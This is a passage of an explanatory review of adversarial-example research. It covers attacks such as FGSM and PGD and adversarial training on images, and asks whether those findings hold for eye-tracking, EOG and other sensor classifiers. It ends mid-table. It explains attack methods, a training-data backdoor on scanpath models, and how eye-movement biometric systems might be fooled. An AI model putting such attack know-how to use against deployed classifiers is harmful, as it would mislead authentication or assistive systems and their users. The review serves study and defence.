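# Do adversarial robustness findings from image classifiers hold for gaze signals and other sensor data?

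## What has been established about adversarial examples on images?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a machine-learning model misclassify it. For example, an attacker can alter a photograph by adding a pattern too faint for a person to notice, and the classifier (a program that sorts inputs into classes) then gives a wrong label, often with high confidence. Research on the problem goes back to at least 2004, but it became a large field only after 2013, when Christian Szegedy and colleagues found the effect in neural networks. Most research since then, on both attacks and defences, has used images.

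Many classifiers take inputs other than images. A sensor signal is a sequence of measurements over time, such as the acceleration of a wrist, the voltage across the heart, or sound. An eye tracker outputs a gaze signal, which is the sequence of estimated eye positions, often with pupil size. Software can use gaze signals to infer what a person is reading or doing. Hagestedt, Backes and Bulling (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Classifiers for Eye-based User Modelling*, were the first to attack such software with adversarial examples. They took both their attack and defence from image research. Whether the rest of that research also applies to gaze and other signals depends on what researchers found and under what conditions.

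### Attacks as an optimisation problem

A classifier $f_\theta$ turns an input $x$ into a score for each class, using parameters $\theta$ that training adjusts. Training works by lowering a loss $L$, a number that is small when the correct class $y$ gets a high score and large when it does not. An attacker runs this the other way. The parameters stay fixed, and the attacker changes the input to raise the loss:

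$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon} L(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y)$$

Here $\delta$ is the perturbation, the change added to the input, and $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. If the model puts $x+\delta$ in a wrong class, then $x+\delta$ is an adversarial example. The attacker does not need to find the true maximum, since any perturbation within the budget that changes the predicted class is enough. A defender has a harder task, because a failed attack does not prove that no adversarial example exists.

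The subscript $p$ indicates how the size of the change is measured. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value. The L2 norm is Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, each image consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. The usual L-infinity budget is 8/255, which lets every number change by up to eight of the 255 brightness steps, about 3% of the range. The usual L2 budget is 0.5, which allows a change of about 2.3 steps per number if spread evenly over the image, or a change of half the range to a single number. On ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, the usual L-infinity budget is 4/255.

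### One step or many

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, which approximates the maximisation in a single step:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x), y))$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives how fast the loss rises as each input value increases. FGSM uses only the sign of the gradient and moves every input value by the full perturbation budget in the direction that increases the loss.

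A classifier with three features can illustrate how FGSM works. It computes the score s = 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5x₃ − 0.4 and answers "class A" when s is positive and "class B" otherwise. The input (0.5, 0.4, 0.2) scores 1.0 − 0.4 + 0.1 − 0.4 = 0.3, so the classifier answers A, which is correct in this example. With the logistic loss, ln(1 + e^−s), the loss is 0.554 and its gradient with respect to the input is about (−0.85, +0.43, −0.21). With an L-infinity budget of 0.1, FGSM lowers the first and third features by 0.1 and raises the second by 0.1, which gives (0.4, 0.5, 0.1). The loss rises to 0.718, and the score falls to 0.8 − 0.5 + 0.05 − 0.4 = −0.05, so the classifier now answers B.

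Moving only the most heavily weighted feature by 0.1 would have lowered the score by 0.2, which is not enough. The flip requires all three changes at once, which together lower the score by 0.1 × (2 + 1 + 0.5) = 0.35. With more features, the total can grow without any single change getting larger. Goodfellow and colleagues based their explanation of adversarial examples on this effect.

Under an L2 budget, the attacker's best move is to shift the input in proportion to the weights, so the most heavily weighted feature moves most. A shift of length 0.131 in this direction reaches the boundary between the classes, while the FGSM shift has an L2 length of 0.173. But the L2 shift moves the first feature by 0.114, which exceeds an L-infinity budget of 0.1. A robustness figure therefore means little without its norm.

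Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many small steps of size $\alpha$:

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\left(x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x_t), y))\right)$$

The projection $\Pi$ brings the result back inside the budget whenever a step overshoots. With $\alpha$ = 0.04, the score in the example falls from 0.3 to 0.16 and then to 0.02. The third step would bring the total change to 0.12 per feature, so the projection cuts it to 0.1, and the score becomes −0.05. FGSM reached the same score because the gradient of a linear classifier has the same signs everywhere. The gradient of a neural network's loss changes with the input, so a direction that works at the start of a long step may be wrong by the end. PGD therefore recomputes the gradient after each short step.

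Most evaluations now use AutoAttack, a fixed package of four attacks that Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published in 2020. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists them as two variants of PGD that set their own step sizes, an attack that searches for the nearest class boundary, and a random search that needs no gradients. An image counts towards a model's robust accuracy only if the model classifies it correctly under all four attacks. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on unaltered images.

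### What the attacker knows and wants

FGSM and PGD are white-box attacks, meaning the attacker has the trained model and can compute its gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker has no access to the model's internals. Some black-box attacks send many queries and use the scores returned for each class, while others need only the final label. An attacker can also train a substitute model, run a white-box attack on it, and try the resulting examples on the target. This works to the extent that adversarial examples have transferability, the tendency of an example made against one model to fool another.

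An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier predicts any wrong class, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it predicts one chosen wrong class $t$. In a targeted attack, the attacker therefore lowers the loss for $t$ instead of raising the loss for the correct class. The two goals are the same when there are only two classes, and otherwise an untargeted attack is at least as easy as a targeted one. In all the leaderboard figures below, any wrong answer counts as a success for the attacker.

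### Adversarial training

Adversarial training means training a model on adversarial examples so that it resists them. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, write it as one optimisation inside another:

$$\min_\theta \sum_{(x,y)} \; \max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon} L(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y)$$

The inner maximisation is the attack, usually a few steps of PGD on each training image. The outer minimisation is ordinary training on the attacked images. Old adversarial examples become less effective as the parameters change, so the procedure has to keep generating new ones.

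In 2014 Goodfellow and colleagues used FGSM for adversarial training on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, giving clean and attacked images equal weight. Their network's error rate fell from 89.4% to 17.9% on FGSM examples and from 0.94% to 0.84% on clean digits. When researchers moved to harder images, they found that making a network more robust raised its error rate on clean images.

Adversarial training is slow because every attack step needs another pass through the network. Wang and colleagues cite estimates that it takes 3 to 30 times as long as ordinary training. One-step training is faster, but the network can abruptly lose its resistance to stronger attacks as it learns to resist the one-step attack. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) describes a fast method that avoided this collapse only half the time. With an added safeguard, it avoided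 collapse in all four runs and reached 50.45% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a small network. A multi-step method scored higher but needed several times as much computation.

### Six findings

Much of the image literature comes down to six findings. The papers named here are the early ones, and their numbers are history.

1. Undefended networks fail under tiny perturbations. Szegedy and colleagues reported this in 2013 in *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks*; on ImageNet, people could not tell the altered pictures from the originals.
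2. Iterative attacks beat one-step attacks. The founding paper is *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), in which Aleksander Madry and colleagues made PGD the standard both for attacking models and for training them.
3. Adversarial examples often fool other models. Szegedy and colleagues saw this in 2013 as well, and in 2016 Nicolas Papernot and colleagues used it for black-box attacks in *Transferability in Machine Learning*.
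4. Adversarial training helps but usually lowers clean accuracy. Madry and colleagues established the benefit, and Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues argued in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2019) that the cost is inherent.
5. Many other defences fall to adaptive attacks, meaning attacks designed with knowledge of the particular defence. Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner made this case in 2018 in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*.
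6. Certified defences, which come with a proof that no perturbation within a stated budget changes the prediction, work at small budgets and at a cost. In 2019 Jeremy Cohen and colleagues brought such guarantees to ImageNet with *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*.

The evidence for the first of these is unusually clear. RobustBench, a public leaderboard that scores image classifiers with AutoAttack, includes one undefended network for comparison. That network correctly classifies 94.78% of clean CIFAR-10 images, but 0.0% when the attack can perturb them by up to 8/255.

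Adversarial examples made against one model often fool another, but the error rate they cause varies widely. In the 2014 MNIST experiment, examples made against the adversarially trained network caused a 40.9% error rate on the original network, compared with 89.4% for examples made against the original network itself. Examples made against the original network caused a 19.6% error rate on the adversarially trained one.

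Estimates of how much adversarial training reduces clean accuracy depend on the comparison. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust models from the leaderboard with undefended networks of the same or a similar architecture. On average, the robust models lose 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, 8.5 points on ImageNet, and 17.5 points on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. A few robust models are more accurate than their match, by less than half a point. Bunzel had to match about half of the models with a related architecture, so the averages are approximate, but there is little doubt that the robust models are less accurate on average.

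Adaptive attacks have lowered the measured robustness of some leaderboard entries, including a recent one near the top. *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) added to the best existing model an operator that suppresses small variations in its internal features. Under AutoAttack, robust accuracy rose from 73.71% to 75.28%, a record. Evaluators then ran PGD with a smooth stand-in for the operator when computing gradients, and the figure fell to 73.10%, slightly below that of the model without the operator. Another defence dropped from 71.28% to 64.20% when evaluators added examples made against the model it was built on. Four defences from 2019 and 2020 keep between 0% and 1.35% robust accuracy under plain AutoAttack, without any adaptive attack.

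RobustBench also shows that provable robustness can come with low clean accuracy. Its one verified entry at 8/255, from 2020, has a provable robust accuracy of 32.24%, close to the 32.64% measured under AutoAttack, but its clean accuracy is just 44.73%. The network has only five layers, which probably accounts for part of the low clean accuracy.

### How robust image classifiers are now

The adversarially trained network of Madry and colleagues is 44.04% accurate on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at 8/255. The top entry in an April 2026 copy of the leaderboard, from Bartoldson and colleagues (2024), reaches 73.71%. Their paper, *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured how robustness depends on model size, the amount of data and the quality of synthetic images. Outside the leaderboard, *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial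 Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reported a higher accuracy of 74.97%.

| CIFAR-10, L-infinity budget 8/255 | Year | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Undefended network | n/a | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Madry and colleagues | 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Verified network | 2020 | 44.73% | 32.24% (proved) |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| *MeanSparse* | 2024 | 93.60% | 73.10% (adaptive attack) |
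| Wu and colleagues | 2025 | 95.76% | 74.97% |

Robustness still comes with lower accuracy on clean images. The model in the last row has higher clean accuracy than the undefended network in the table, but that network is old, and the best ordinary classifier that Bunzel lists for CIFAR-10 reaches 99.50%. The best robust model also still gets a quarter of the images wrong under a perturbation that most people would barely notice.

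Progress on the leaderboard has slowed. Bunzel reports that its newest model dates from 2024, so the 2025 result is missing from it. Bunzel also gives 75.28% as the top CIFAR-10 score, which is the *MeanSparse* figure from before the adaptive attack.

On ImageNet at 4/255, the best leaderboard model in Bunzel's comparison has 78.80% clean and 62.12% robust accuracy. It also uses the *MeanSparse* operator, and its robust accuracy was measured with AutoAttack alone, so the robust figure may be somewhat too high. Two papers report higher robust accuracy. Wang and colleagues reached 71.0% in 2024 by adversarially training a model with a billion parameters on more than a billion images. Wu, Huang and colleagues reported 71.54% under AutoAttack in *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data* (2025).

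Much of the recent gain in robustness comes from more training data. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, but each of the top ten leaderboard entries relies on between 20 million and 300 million synthetic ones, either directly or through the model it builds on. When Wu and colleagues trained one of their smaller models on the original images alone, it had 77.16% clean accuracy and 56.85% robust accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack. When nine in ten training images were synthetic, it had 94.40% and 73.77%. Pan, Tang and colleagues suggest in *Rethinking RobustBench* that some of this gain may be an artefact, because synthetic training images can closely resemble the benchmark's test images. These results come from a setting where a generator can supply almost unlimited realistic training examples, and few kinds of sensor data have such a generator.

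### Three ways a finding can carry over

The statement that an image finding also holds for sensor signals can mean at least three things, and researchers can easily show that it is true in one sense and then claim that it is true in another.

The weakest claim is that adversarial examples exist for a given kind of data. For heart recordings, one convincing experiment can establish this by perturbing the recordings within some limit and causing a classifier to make mistakes.

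A stronger claim is that the effect is about as large on sensor data as on images, but this is hard to test because the results are hard to compare. A perturbation limit of 8/255 on pixel values has no direct equivalent in millivolts or degrees of eye rotation. Accuracy under attack also has to be judged against the number of classes, since 30% is well above chance on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, but slightly below chance on a task with three.

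Another claim is that the method used to measure or fix the problem on images also works on gaze signals. That method, PGD, needs a gradient. Many gaze classifiers first divide the signal into fixations, when the eye rests on one spot, and saccades, the fast jumps in between, and then compute summary features from these. A hard rule for where a fixation begins has no useful gradient, so an attack that works on pixels may need changes before it can run on raw gaze. If the attack runs but fails, the classifier may be robust, or the attack may not suit the data.

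Some of the three may carry over to sensor data without the others. For example, adversarial training could work on a sensor classifier while reducing clean accuracy far less than it does on CIFAR-10, or not at all, as on MNIST in 2014. The finding would then carry over only in part.

Hagestedt and colleagues noted in 2020 that researchers had already explored many attacks and defences, but called it "an open question whether their findings that are predominantly on images carry over" to eye data. As a first step towards an answer, they tried adversarial training on a gaze classifier and found it partially successful.

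## What has been shown on eye-movement data?

Hagestedt and colleagues attacked a classifier that predicts whether a person is reading a comic, a newspaper or a textbook. Its input is a list of 54 numbers that summarise 45 seconds of the gaze signal. An attacker can change either the eye positions or this summary, whereas an attacker on CIFAR-10 changes the pixels that the classifier takes as input. The two gaze attacks differ a lot in difficulty and realism.

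### From eye positions to 54 features

The recordings come from a 2019 study in which Julian Steil and colleagues had 20 people read the three kinds of document in virtual reality. Thirty times a second, the eye tracker in the headset output a horizontal and a vertical position, each between 0 and 1, together with the pupil diameter and a confidence value. Hagestedt and colleagues grouped these samples into three kinds of event:

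- A fixation is a run of at least three consecutive samples (0.1 seconds) whose positions lie within a radius of 0.05.
- A blink is a run of at least three samples in which both positions and the confidence are zero, which is what the tracker outputs when it cannot find the eye.
- A saccade is the movement between two fixations, or between a fixation and a blink if at least one sample separates them.

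A 45-second window holds 1,350 samples, and the software reduces the events in it to 54 features. Eight describe fixations (for example, their rate, mean duration and longest duration), 12 describe saccades, three describe blinks and four describe pupil diameter. One is the ratio of saccades to fixations. Another 24 come from "wordbooks", which are counts of sequences of up to four saccades. The last two estimate how far and in which direction the person was reading.

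All but two of these features follow a method that Bulling and other colleagues published in 2010 for recognising office work from EOG, the electrical recording of eye movements. The published dataset, *Data for "Eye Movement Analysis for Activity Recognition Using Electrooculography"*, contains about eight hours of recordings from eight people who copied text, read, took notes, watched a video and browsed the web.

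### One moved sample can erase a fixation

Suppose the eye rests at (0.50, 0.40) for five samples, or about 0.17 seconds. By the rule above, this is one fixation. An attacker then moves the middle sample by 0.11, to (0.61, 0.40). Two points inside a circle of radius 0.05 are at most 0.10 apart, so the moved sample no longer fits in a circle with either neighbour. Only two samples remain on each side of it, fewer than the three a fixation needs, so the fixation disappears. The saccades into and out of it merge into one. This changes the fixation rate, the saccade rate, the mean duration and the wordbook counts.

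A move of 0.09 would have had almost no effect, because all five samples would still fit in one circle. The fixation would last as long as before, and its mean position would shift by only 0.018. The number of fixations therefore stays constant as the sample moves away and then drops suddenly, so the fixation rule gives PGD no useful gradient.

Erasing a longer fixation requires moving more samples, because the attacker must leave no three resting samples in a row. A fixation of eight samples needs two moves, and one of ten needs three. A single move can also add a fixation. If the attacker moves the fourth of seven samples, two fixations of three samples remain, with a zero-length saccade between them. One such change would barely affect averages over 45 seconds of reading, so a real attack would probably need many.

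### The attack on the features

The results that Hagestedt and colleagues report come from attacks on the 54 features themselves, after the fixation rule has been applied, so the missing gradient was not an obstacle. Their main target was a support vector machine, or SVM, a type of classifier that gaze researchers often used at the time. To decide between two classes, an SVM compares the input $x$ with stored training examples $x_i$:

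$$s(x) = b + \sum_i a_i \exp(-\gamma \|x - x_i\|^2)$$

The weights $a_i$ are positive for examples of one class and negative for the other, and the sign of $s$ determines the predicted class. Hagestedt and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 1/54. Each exponential falls smoothly as the input moves away from the stored example, so the score has a gradient that FGSM can use. To distinguish three document types, the classifier combines several such scores. They tested it each time on a reader whose data it had not trained on, and it was right 89% of the time, compared with a third for random guessing.

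The attack was a variant of FGSM for the L2 norm. Hagestedt and colleagues increased the size of the perturbation in steps of 0.1 until the classifier gave a wrong answer or the size reached a maximum. They chose the maximum that lowered average accuracy the most. Choosing a separate maximum for each reader made almost no difference, so an attacker would not need the victim's data to set it.

The untargeted attack reduced the SVM's accuracy from 0.89 to 0.24. Hagestedt and colleagues then tested the same adversarial examples on a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. A decision tree compares features with fixed thresholds and has no gradient, so FGSM cannot attack a forest directly. The examples still transferred, lowering the forest's accuracy from 0.86 to 0.43, which is above chance.

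The table gives accuracy under each attack, the mean perturbation size, and the mean distance between two unaltered samples. Before the targeted attacks, the SVM classified 87% to 90% of samples correctly. The last column comes from a retraining experiment described below.

| Attack | SVM | Random forest | Mean perturbation (SVM) | Mean distance between unaltered samples | Retrained SVM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
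| Untargeted | 0.24 | 0.43 | 4.35 | 7.76 | 0.56 |
| Comic to newspaper | 0.08 | 0.09 | 3.27 | 5.94 | 0.53 |
| Comic to textbook | 0.03 | 0.45 | 5.34 | 5.94 | 0.16 |
| Newspaper to comic | 0.02 | 0.23 | 8.89 | 5.42 | 0.00 |
| Newspaper to textbook | 0.40 | 0.58 | 2.58 | 5.42 | 0.49 |
| Textbook to comic | 0.02 | 0.51 | 4.97 | 4.59 | 0.68 |
| Textbook to newspaper | 0.00 | 0.38 | 1.75 | 4.59 | 0.07 |

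The SVM's accuracy of 0.24 under the untargeted attack probably makes it look more robust than it was, because the attack was weaker than it could have been. Most of the targeted attacks lowered accuracy further, although an untargeted attack should be at least as easy. Choosing the more damaging target for each document type reduces accuracy to 0.03 on comics, 0.02 on newspapers and 0.00 on textbooks, or about 0.02 on average. The newspaper-to-comic attack needed very large perturbations, but replacing it with the newspaper-to-textbook attack still gives an average of 0.14. This comparison is rough because the perturbations differ in size from attack to attack.

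### Were the perturbations small?

Hagestedt and colleagues call a perturbation small if it is shorter than the average distance between two unaltered samples. The untargeted attack passes this lenient test, with a perturbation of 4.35 against an average distance of 7.76. That is 56% of the distance, so a sample moved that far directly towards another at the average distance would end up closer to it than to its own starting point. On CIFAR-10, an attacker may change each pixel value by up to 8/255, which is far less than the difference between two unrelated photographs.

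The textbook-to-newspaper attack is much better evidence. Each targeted attack used samples of only one document type, so 4.59 is the average distance between two samples of textbook reading. A change of 1.75, or 38% of that distance, made the SVM misclassify nearly all textbook samples. The newspaper-to-comic attack was at the other extreme. It needed a change of 8.89, which is more than the average distance of 5.42 between two samples of newspaper reading. That perturbation is not small by the standard of Hagestedt and colleagues, and the textbook-to-comic perturbation also narrowly fails their test.

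The absolute sizes are hard to interpret because Hagestedt and colleagues give 2.0 as the highest maximum perturbation they used but report average perturbations several times as large, without explaining the discrepancy. They may have measured the maximum and the averages on differently scaled features. The ratios between distances are therefore safer to use than the distances themselves.

### Retraining on adversarial examples

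To defend the classifier, Hagestedt and colleagues drew half of the training samples at random, made adversarial examples from them, and trained a new SVM on these together with the original data. They then attacked the new SVM. Its accuracy was 0.56 under the untargeted attack, up from 0.24, and 0.86 on clean data, down from 0.89. With adversarial examples from only 10% of the training samples, accuracy was 0.46 under attack and 0.88 on clean data. Hagestedt and colleagues suggest that clean accuracy fell so little because the classifier had more data to learn from.

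The results for targeted attacks are much less encouraging. The newspaper-to-comic attack still reduced accuracy to 0.00, although retraining raised the mean perturbation it needed to 16.67, about three times the distance between two newspaper samples. Retraining failed more clearly against the textbook-to-newspaper attack, which reduced accuracy to 0.07 with a perturbation of only 2.39, about half the distance between two textbook samples.

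These figures also change how the 0.56 should be interpreted. If the attacker again picks the more damaging target for each document type, and newspaper-to-comic is excluded because of its size, the retrained SVM is at most 24% accurate, compared with 14% before retraining. By this measure, which is closer to how RobustBench scores image models, the defence gained about ten points, rather than the 32 measured under the untargeted attack.

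The procedure was also weaker than adversarial training on images because Hagestedt and colleagues generated their adversarial examples only once, against the original SVM. The partial failure therefore does not show how well full adversarial training would work on gaze, and evidence on that has to come from other signals.

### What the experiment leaves open

FGSM changed the 54 features as if they were independent, but several are related by arithmetic. For example, the ratio of saccades to fixations must equal the saccade rate divided by the fixation rate. With 3.0 fixations and 2.7 saccades per second, the ratio is 0.9. If an attack raises the fixation rate to 3.3 and leaves the other two features unchanged, no recording could produce the result. Similarly, the mean fixation duration cannot exceed the longest. Hagestedt and colleagues do not report checking whether their altered features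 correspond to any possible eye movements. This does not matter if an attacker has broken into the software and can write to the feature list, but the success rates above may be far too high for an attacker who can only alter the gaze signal.

Hagestedt and colleagues also describe an attack on raw gaze, which changes single samples at random until the classifier gives a wrong answer. This attack needs no gradient, so the fixation rule does not block it. They list as a limitation that they tried it with only one method of detecting fixations. They report no accuracy under this attack, since all the figures in their results concern attacks on features. They call the feature-level attack "the most vulnerable setting", which suggests that the raw-gaze attack was less successful. The abstract of the conference version does not mention raw gaze. It is plausible that altering eye positions can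 fool this classifier, given how easily a fixation disappears, but there are no published numbers to support this.

Hagestedt and colleagues also did not run PGD, although it needs only a gradient, which the SVM has. They tested no neural networks, the source of most of the image findings. All of the results are from 20 readers and one task.

### Neural networks on eye and head tracking

Gaze research has since moved towards neural networks. *EM-DARTS* (Qin, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes this change in software that identifies people by their eye movements. Early systems used hand-made features such as fixation duration, but from 2019 on, researchers trained networks directly on the raw recordings. No fixation rule processes the data before it enters such a network, so the gradient reaches every measurement, just as an image classifier's gradient reaches every pixel. Image attacks can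 therefore run on these networks almost unchanged.

Kundu, Denton and colleagues (2025), in *Securing Virtual Reality Experiences*, attacked three networks that estimate cybersickness, the nausea, eye strain and disorientation that virtual reality can cause. A headset can respond to these estimates by blurring the picture or narrowing the field of view, so an attacker who fools the network can stop this response or trigger the wrong one. The data came from 27 people in five virtual scenes, such as a roller coaster, and included gaze direction, pupil size and position, how far the eyes were open, and head rotation. Each network took sequences of 90 time steps and sorted them into four levels of sickness.

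Kundu and colleagues used FGSM and 20 steps of PGD, both with a budget of 0.1. They also used the Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest perturbation that causes a mistake and has no fixed budget.

| Accuracy | CNN-LSTM | GRU | LSTM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No attack | 90% | 90% | 91% |
| FGSM | 49% | 56% | 52% |
| PGD | 29% | 33% | 28% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 18% | 18% | 16% |

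PGD brought all three networks close to the 25% accuracy of random guessing among four classes. With the same budget as FGSM, it lowered accuracy by another 20 to 24 points on every network. This is the first evidence from eye tracking for the second image finding, that iterative attacks beat one-step attacks. It also suggests that Hagestedt and colleagues understated the problem by using an attack that moved along a single direction.

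Kundu and colleagues perturbed eye and head data together and did not report attacks on the eye data alone, so their experiment does not isolate the effect of perturbing gaze. Gaze probably accounted for most of the attack's effect, because they found that eye-tracking features contributed much more to the networks' decisions than head-tracking features did.

The size of the perturbation is uncertain here too, because gaze direction, pupil diameter and eye openness have different units, and the meaning of a budget of 0.1 depends on how the inputs were scaled. Kundu and colleagues argue that image attacks cannot be applied directly to headset sensors and that an attack must account for the order of the measurements. Yet their definition of an adversarial example limits only the overall size of the change, so the altered sequence may be a movement that eyes cannot make.

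Searches in December 2026 for attacks on gaze sequences published after 2020 found only this study. It uses stronger attacks and more modern classifiers than Hagestedt and colleagues did, and its results are similar to those for undefended image classifiers. But it covers only one task and one set of eye recordings.

### Electrical recordings of eye movements

An EOG system records eye movements as a voltage rather than a position, using electrodes on the skin around the eyes. Some patients who cannot move or speak can use it to communicate. *Electrooculography-based continuous eye-writing recognition system for efficient assistive communication systems* (Fang and Shinozaki, 2018) describes a system that recognises characters from the strokes a user traces with their eyes. If someone attacked a system like this, the patient's words would come out wrong.

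The searches found only one adversarial attack on EOG, and it is older than the gaze experiment. In *Adversarial Attacks on Time Series*, Karim, Majumdar and Darabi (2019) attacked classifiers on 42 datasets from a public archive, which ranged from heart recordings to engine sensors. Two of them are EOG recordings, one of horizontal and one of vertical eye movements.

Karim and colleagues attacked two classifiers. One is a neural network with three convolutional layers. The other copies the label of the training recording most similar to the input. It measures similarity by dynamic time warping (DTW), a distance that allows one sequence to be locally stretched or compressed in time to match the other. The DTW classifier has no gradient, so they trained a small "student" network to imitate its answers and attacked the student instead.

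The attack itself is a third network, $g$, which takes a recording $x$ and outputs an altered one. Karim and colleagues trained it to lower a sum of two losses:

$$L = \beta \, L_x(g(x), x) + L_y(f(g(x)), f(x))$$

The first term grows with the difference between the altered and the original recording. The second is small when the classifier $f$ ranks a chosen target class first and keeps the other classes in their original order. The weight $\beta$ balances the two terms, and Karim and colleagues tried five values from 0.1 to 0.00001. Unlike the budget in PGD, $\beta$ does not strictly limit the size of the change. Once trained, the network produces an adversarial example in a single pass.

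The white-box attack could use the classifier's probabilities and, for the convolutional network, its gradient. The black-box attack could use only the predicted label and always relied on a student model. The table gives the number of recordings that the classifier got right before the attack and wrong after it.

| Adversarial examples found | Network, white-box | Network, black-box | DTW, white-box | DTW, black-box |
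| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Horizontal EOG | 120 | 2 | 35 | 36 |
| Vertical EOG | 12 | 24 | 33 | 33 |

These counts show that adversarial examples exist for EOG, including for a classifier without gradients. They are little help in judging how vulnerable EOG classifiers are, because Karim and colleagues do not report how many recordings they tried to attack. The number of recordings a classifier labeled correctly before the attack was probably low. *Back to Basics* (2023) compared seven methods for classifying time series, and the best accuracy was 65% on the horizontal recordings and 56% on the vertical ones.

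The counts also depend heavily on how well the attack was tuned. On the vertical recordings, the white-box attack on the network found 12 adversarial examples and the black-box attack found 24, even though the white-box attacker has strictly more information. The white-box count is probably low because training the attack network went badly, not because the classifier was robust. Karim and colleagues saw the same sensitivity on another dataset, where their white-box attack on the convolutional network found one adversarial example when the target was the first class and 37 when it was the second.

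The mean squared change on the EOG recordings was between 0.049 and 0.068. If the recordings were scaled to a variance of one, a typical change was about a quarter of a standard deviation, which would be visible on a plot.

Newer attacks on time series have not filled this gap. *GENADA* (2026) also trains a network to generate adversarial examples, and it comes close to the strength of iterative attacks in much less time. But its evaluation covers only two-class problems, and the datasets it names contain no eye recordings.

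### Related attacks that are not adversarial examples

Several other papers describe similar-sounding attacks on eye-tracking systems but address different questions. *Follow My Eyes* (Romero, Ali and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoor attack on models that predict a scanpath, the sequence of fixations a person will make while searching a scene. The attacker plants altered examples in the training data, so that a trigger in the scene or in the search instruction later produces a wrong prediction. With 540 altered examples, 2.5% of the training data, one version of the attack succeeded in up to 93.5% of cases. The attack changes the model as well as the input, and gaze is the model's output, so the result does not show what happens when someone perturbs a gaze signal. Other attacks, such as those in *Vulnerability of Appearance-based Gaze Estimation* (2021), target the camera images from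 which a tracker estimates gaze.

There is little evidence on eye-movement data, perhaps partly because eye-movement research is a small field. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Physiological Computing*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2021) counted the publications whose titles named each signal. They found 155,000 for brain recordings and 104,000 for heart recordings, but 16,900 for eye movements and 2,690 for EOG.

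The most surprising gap is in research on software that identifies people by their eye movements, since an attacker has an obvious motive to fool it. These systems are becoming accurate. In *Evaluating the long-term viability of eye-tracking for continuous authentication in virtual reality* (2025), a transformer network recognised headset users with over 95% accuracy when its training data included recordings from all three rounds of a 26-month study.

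The searches found two kinds of attack on eye-movement biometric systems, and neither uses a computed perturbation. In *Assessing the Privacy Risk of Cross-Platform Identity Linkage using Eye Movement Biometrics* (2024), the attacker steals a recording of the victim from one device and presents it to another. In *Beyond Gaze Points* (2024), which combines eye movements with brain recordings, the attacker submits a million random feature lists. Random guessing is a weak test of adversarial robustness, because a classifier that rejects a million random inputs may still accept one computed from its gradient.

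An attacker could make an adversarial example by altering a recording of their own eye movements until the network accepted it as the victim's. Qin and colleagues describe eye movements as resistant to forgery because they are impossible to reproduce, but this attack would not require reproducing them. The searches found no published attempt at it.

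## Do attacks designed for images also fool classifiers of other sensor signals?

There is far more evidence on classifiers of brain recordings, body movement and many other signals than on gaze classifiers. The experiments test two of the findings from images: that undefended networks fail under small perturbations, and that iterative attacks work better than one-step attacks. Most of the attacks are white-box and untargeted, and in all of them the attacker alters stored data rather than the physical signal.

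### General time series

Researchers usually test these attacks on the UCR archive, a public collection of labelled time series from many fields. In 2019 Fawaz, Forestier and colleagues, in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Time Series Classification*, attacked a ResNet, a deep convolutional network whose design comes from image recognition, on 85 of the archive's datasets. They used FGSM and the basic iterative method (BIM), which is almost identical to PGD, with an L-infinity budget of 0.1.

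*Deep learning for time series classification* (2020), Fawaz's thesis, reports that FGSM lowered accuracy by 43.2% on average and BIM by 56.89%. In a dataset-by-dataset comparison of the two attacks, the probability of such a difference arising by chance was below one in a quadrillion. Accuracy fell on every dataset except the smallest, where the network had overfitted and was only 30% accurate before the attacks.

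Classifiers of short series were harder to fool. ItalyPowerDemand, whose series have only 24 values, was the second most resistant dataset. The linear argument of Goodfellow and colleagues predicts this effect of length. Suppose a classifier gives n values the same weight w, and the values vary independently with a standard deviation of 1. Its score then varies by about w√n from one input to the next, while FGSM can shift it by εwn, which is ε√n times the natural variation. With a budget ε of 0.1, this ratio is 0.49 for 24 values and 2.0 for 400 values. In real recordings each value resembles the one before, so length probably helps the attacker less than this calculation implies.

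*GENADA* more recently compared one-step and iterative attacks on three two-class datasets from the same archive. The datasets were PowerCons (household electricity use), GunPoint (hand movements) and Strawberry (light spectra of fruit purees). The targets were an LSTM (a recurrent network), PatchTST (a transformer) and ResCNN (a convolutional network). The budget was between 0.3 and 0.4 on normalised data, and the iterative attack took ten steps. The table gives the fooling rate, the share of predictions that changed under attack.

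| Dataset and network | FGSM | Iterative FGSM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PowerCons, LSTM | 36.1% | 11.3% |
| PowerCons, PatchTST | 38.2% | 67.4% |
| PowerCons, ResCNN | 38.2% | 88.7% |
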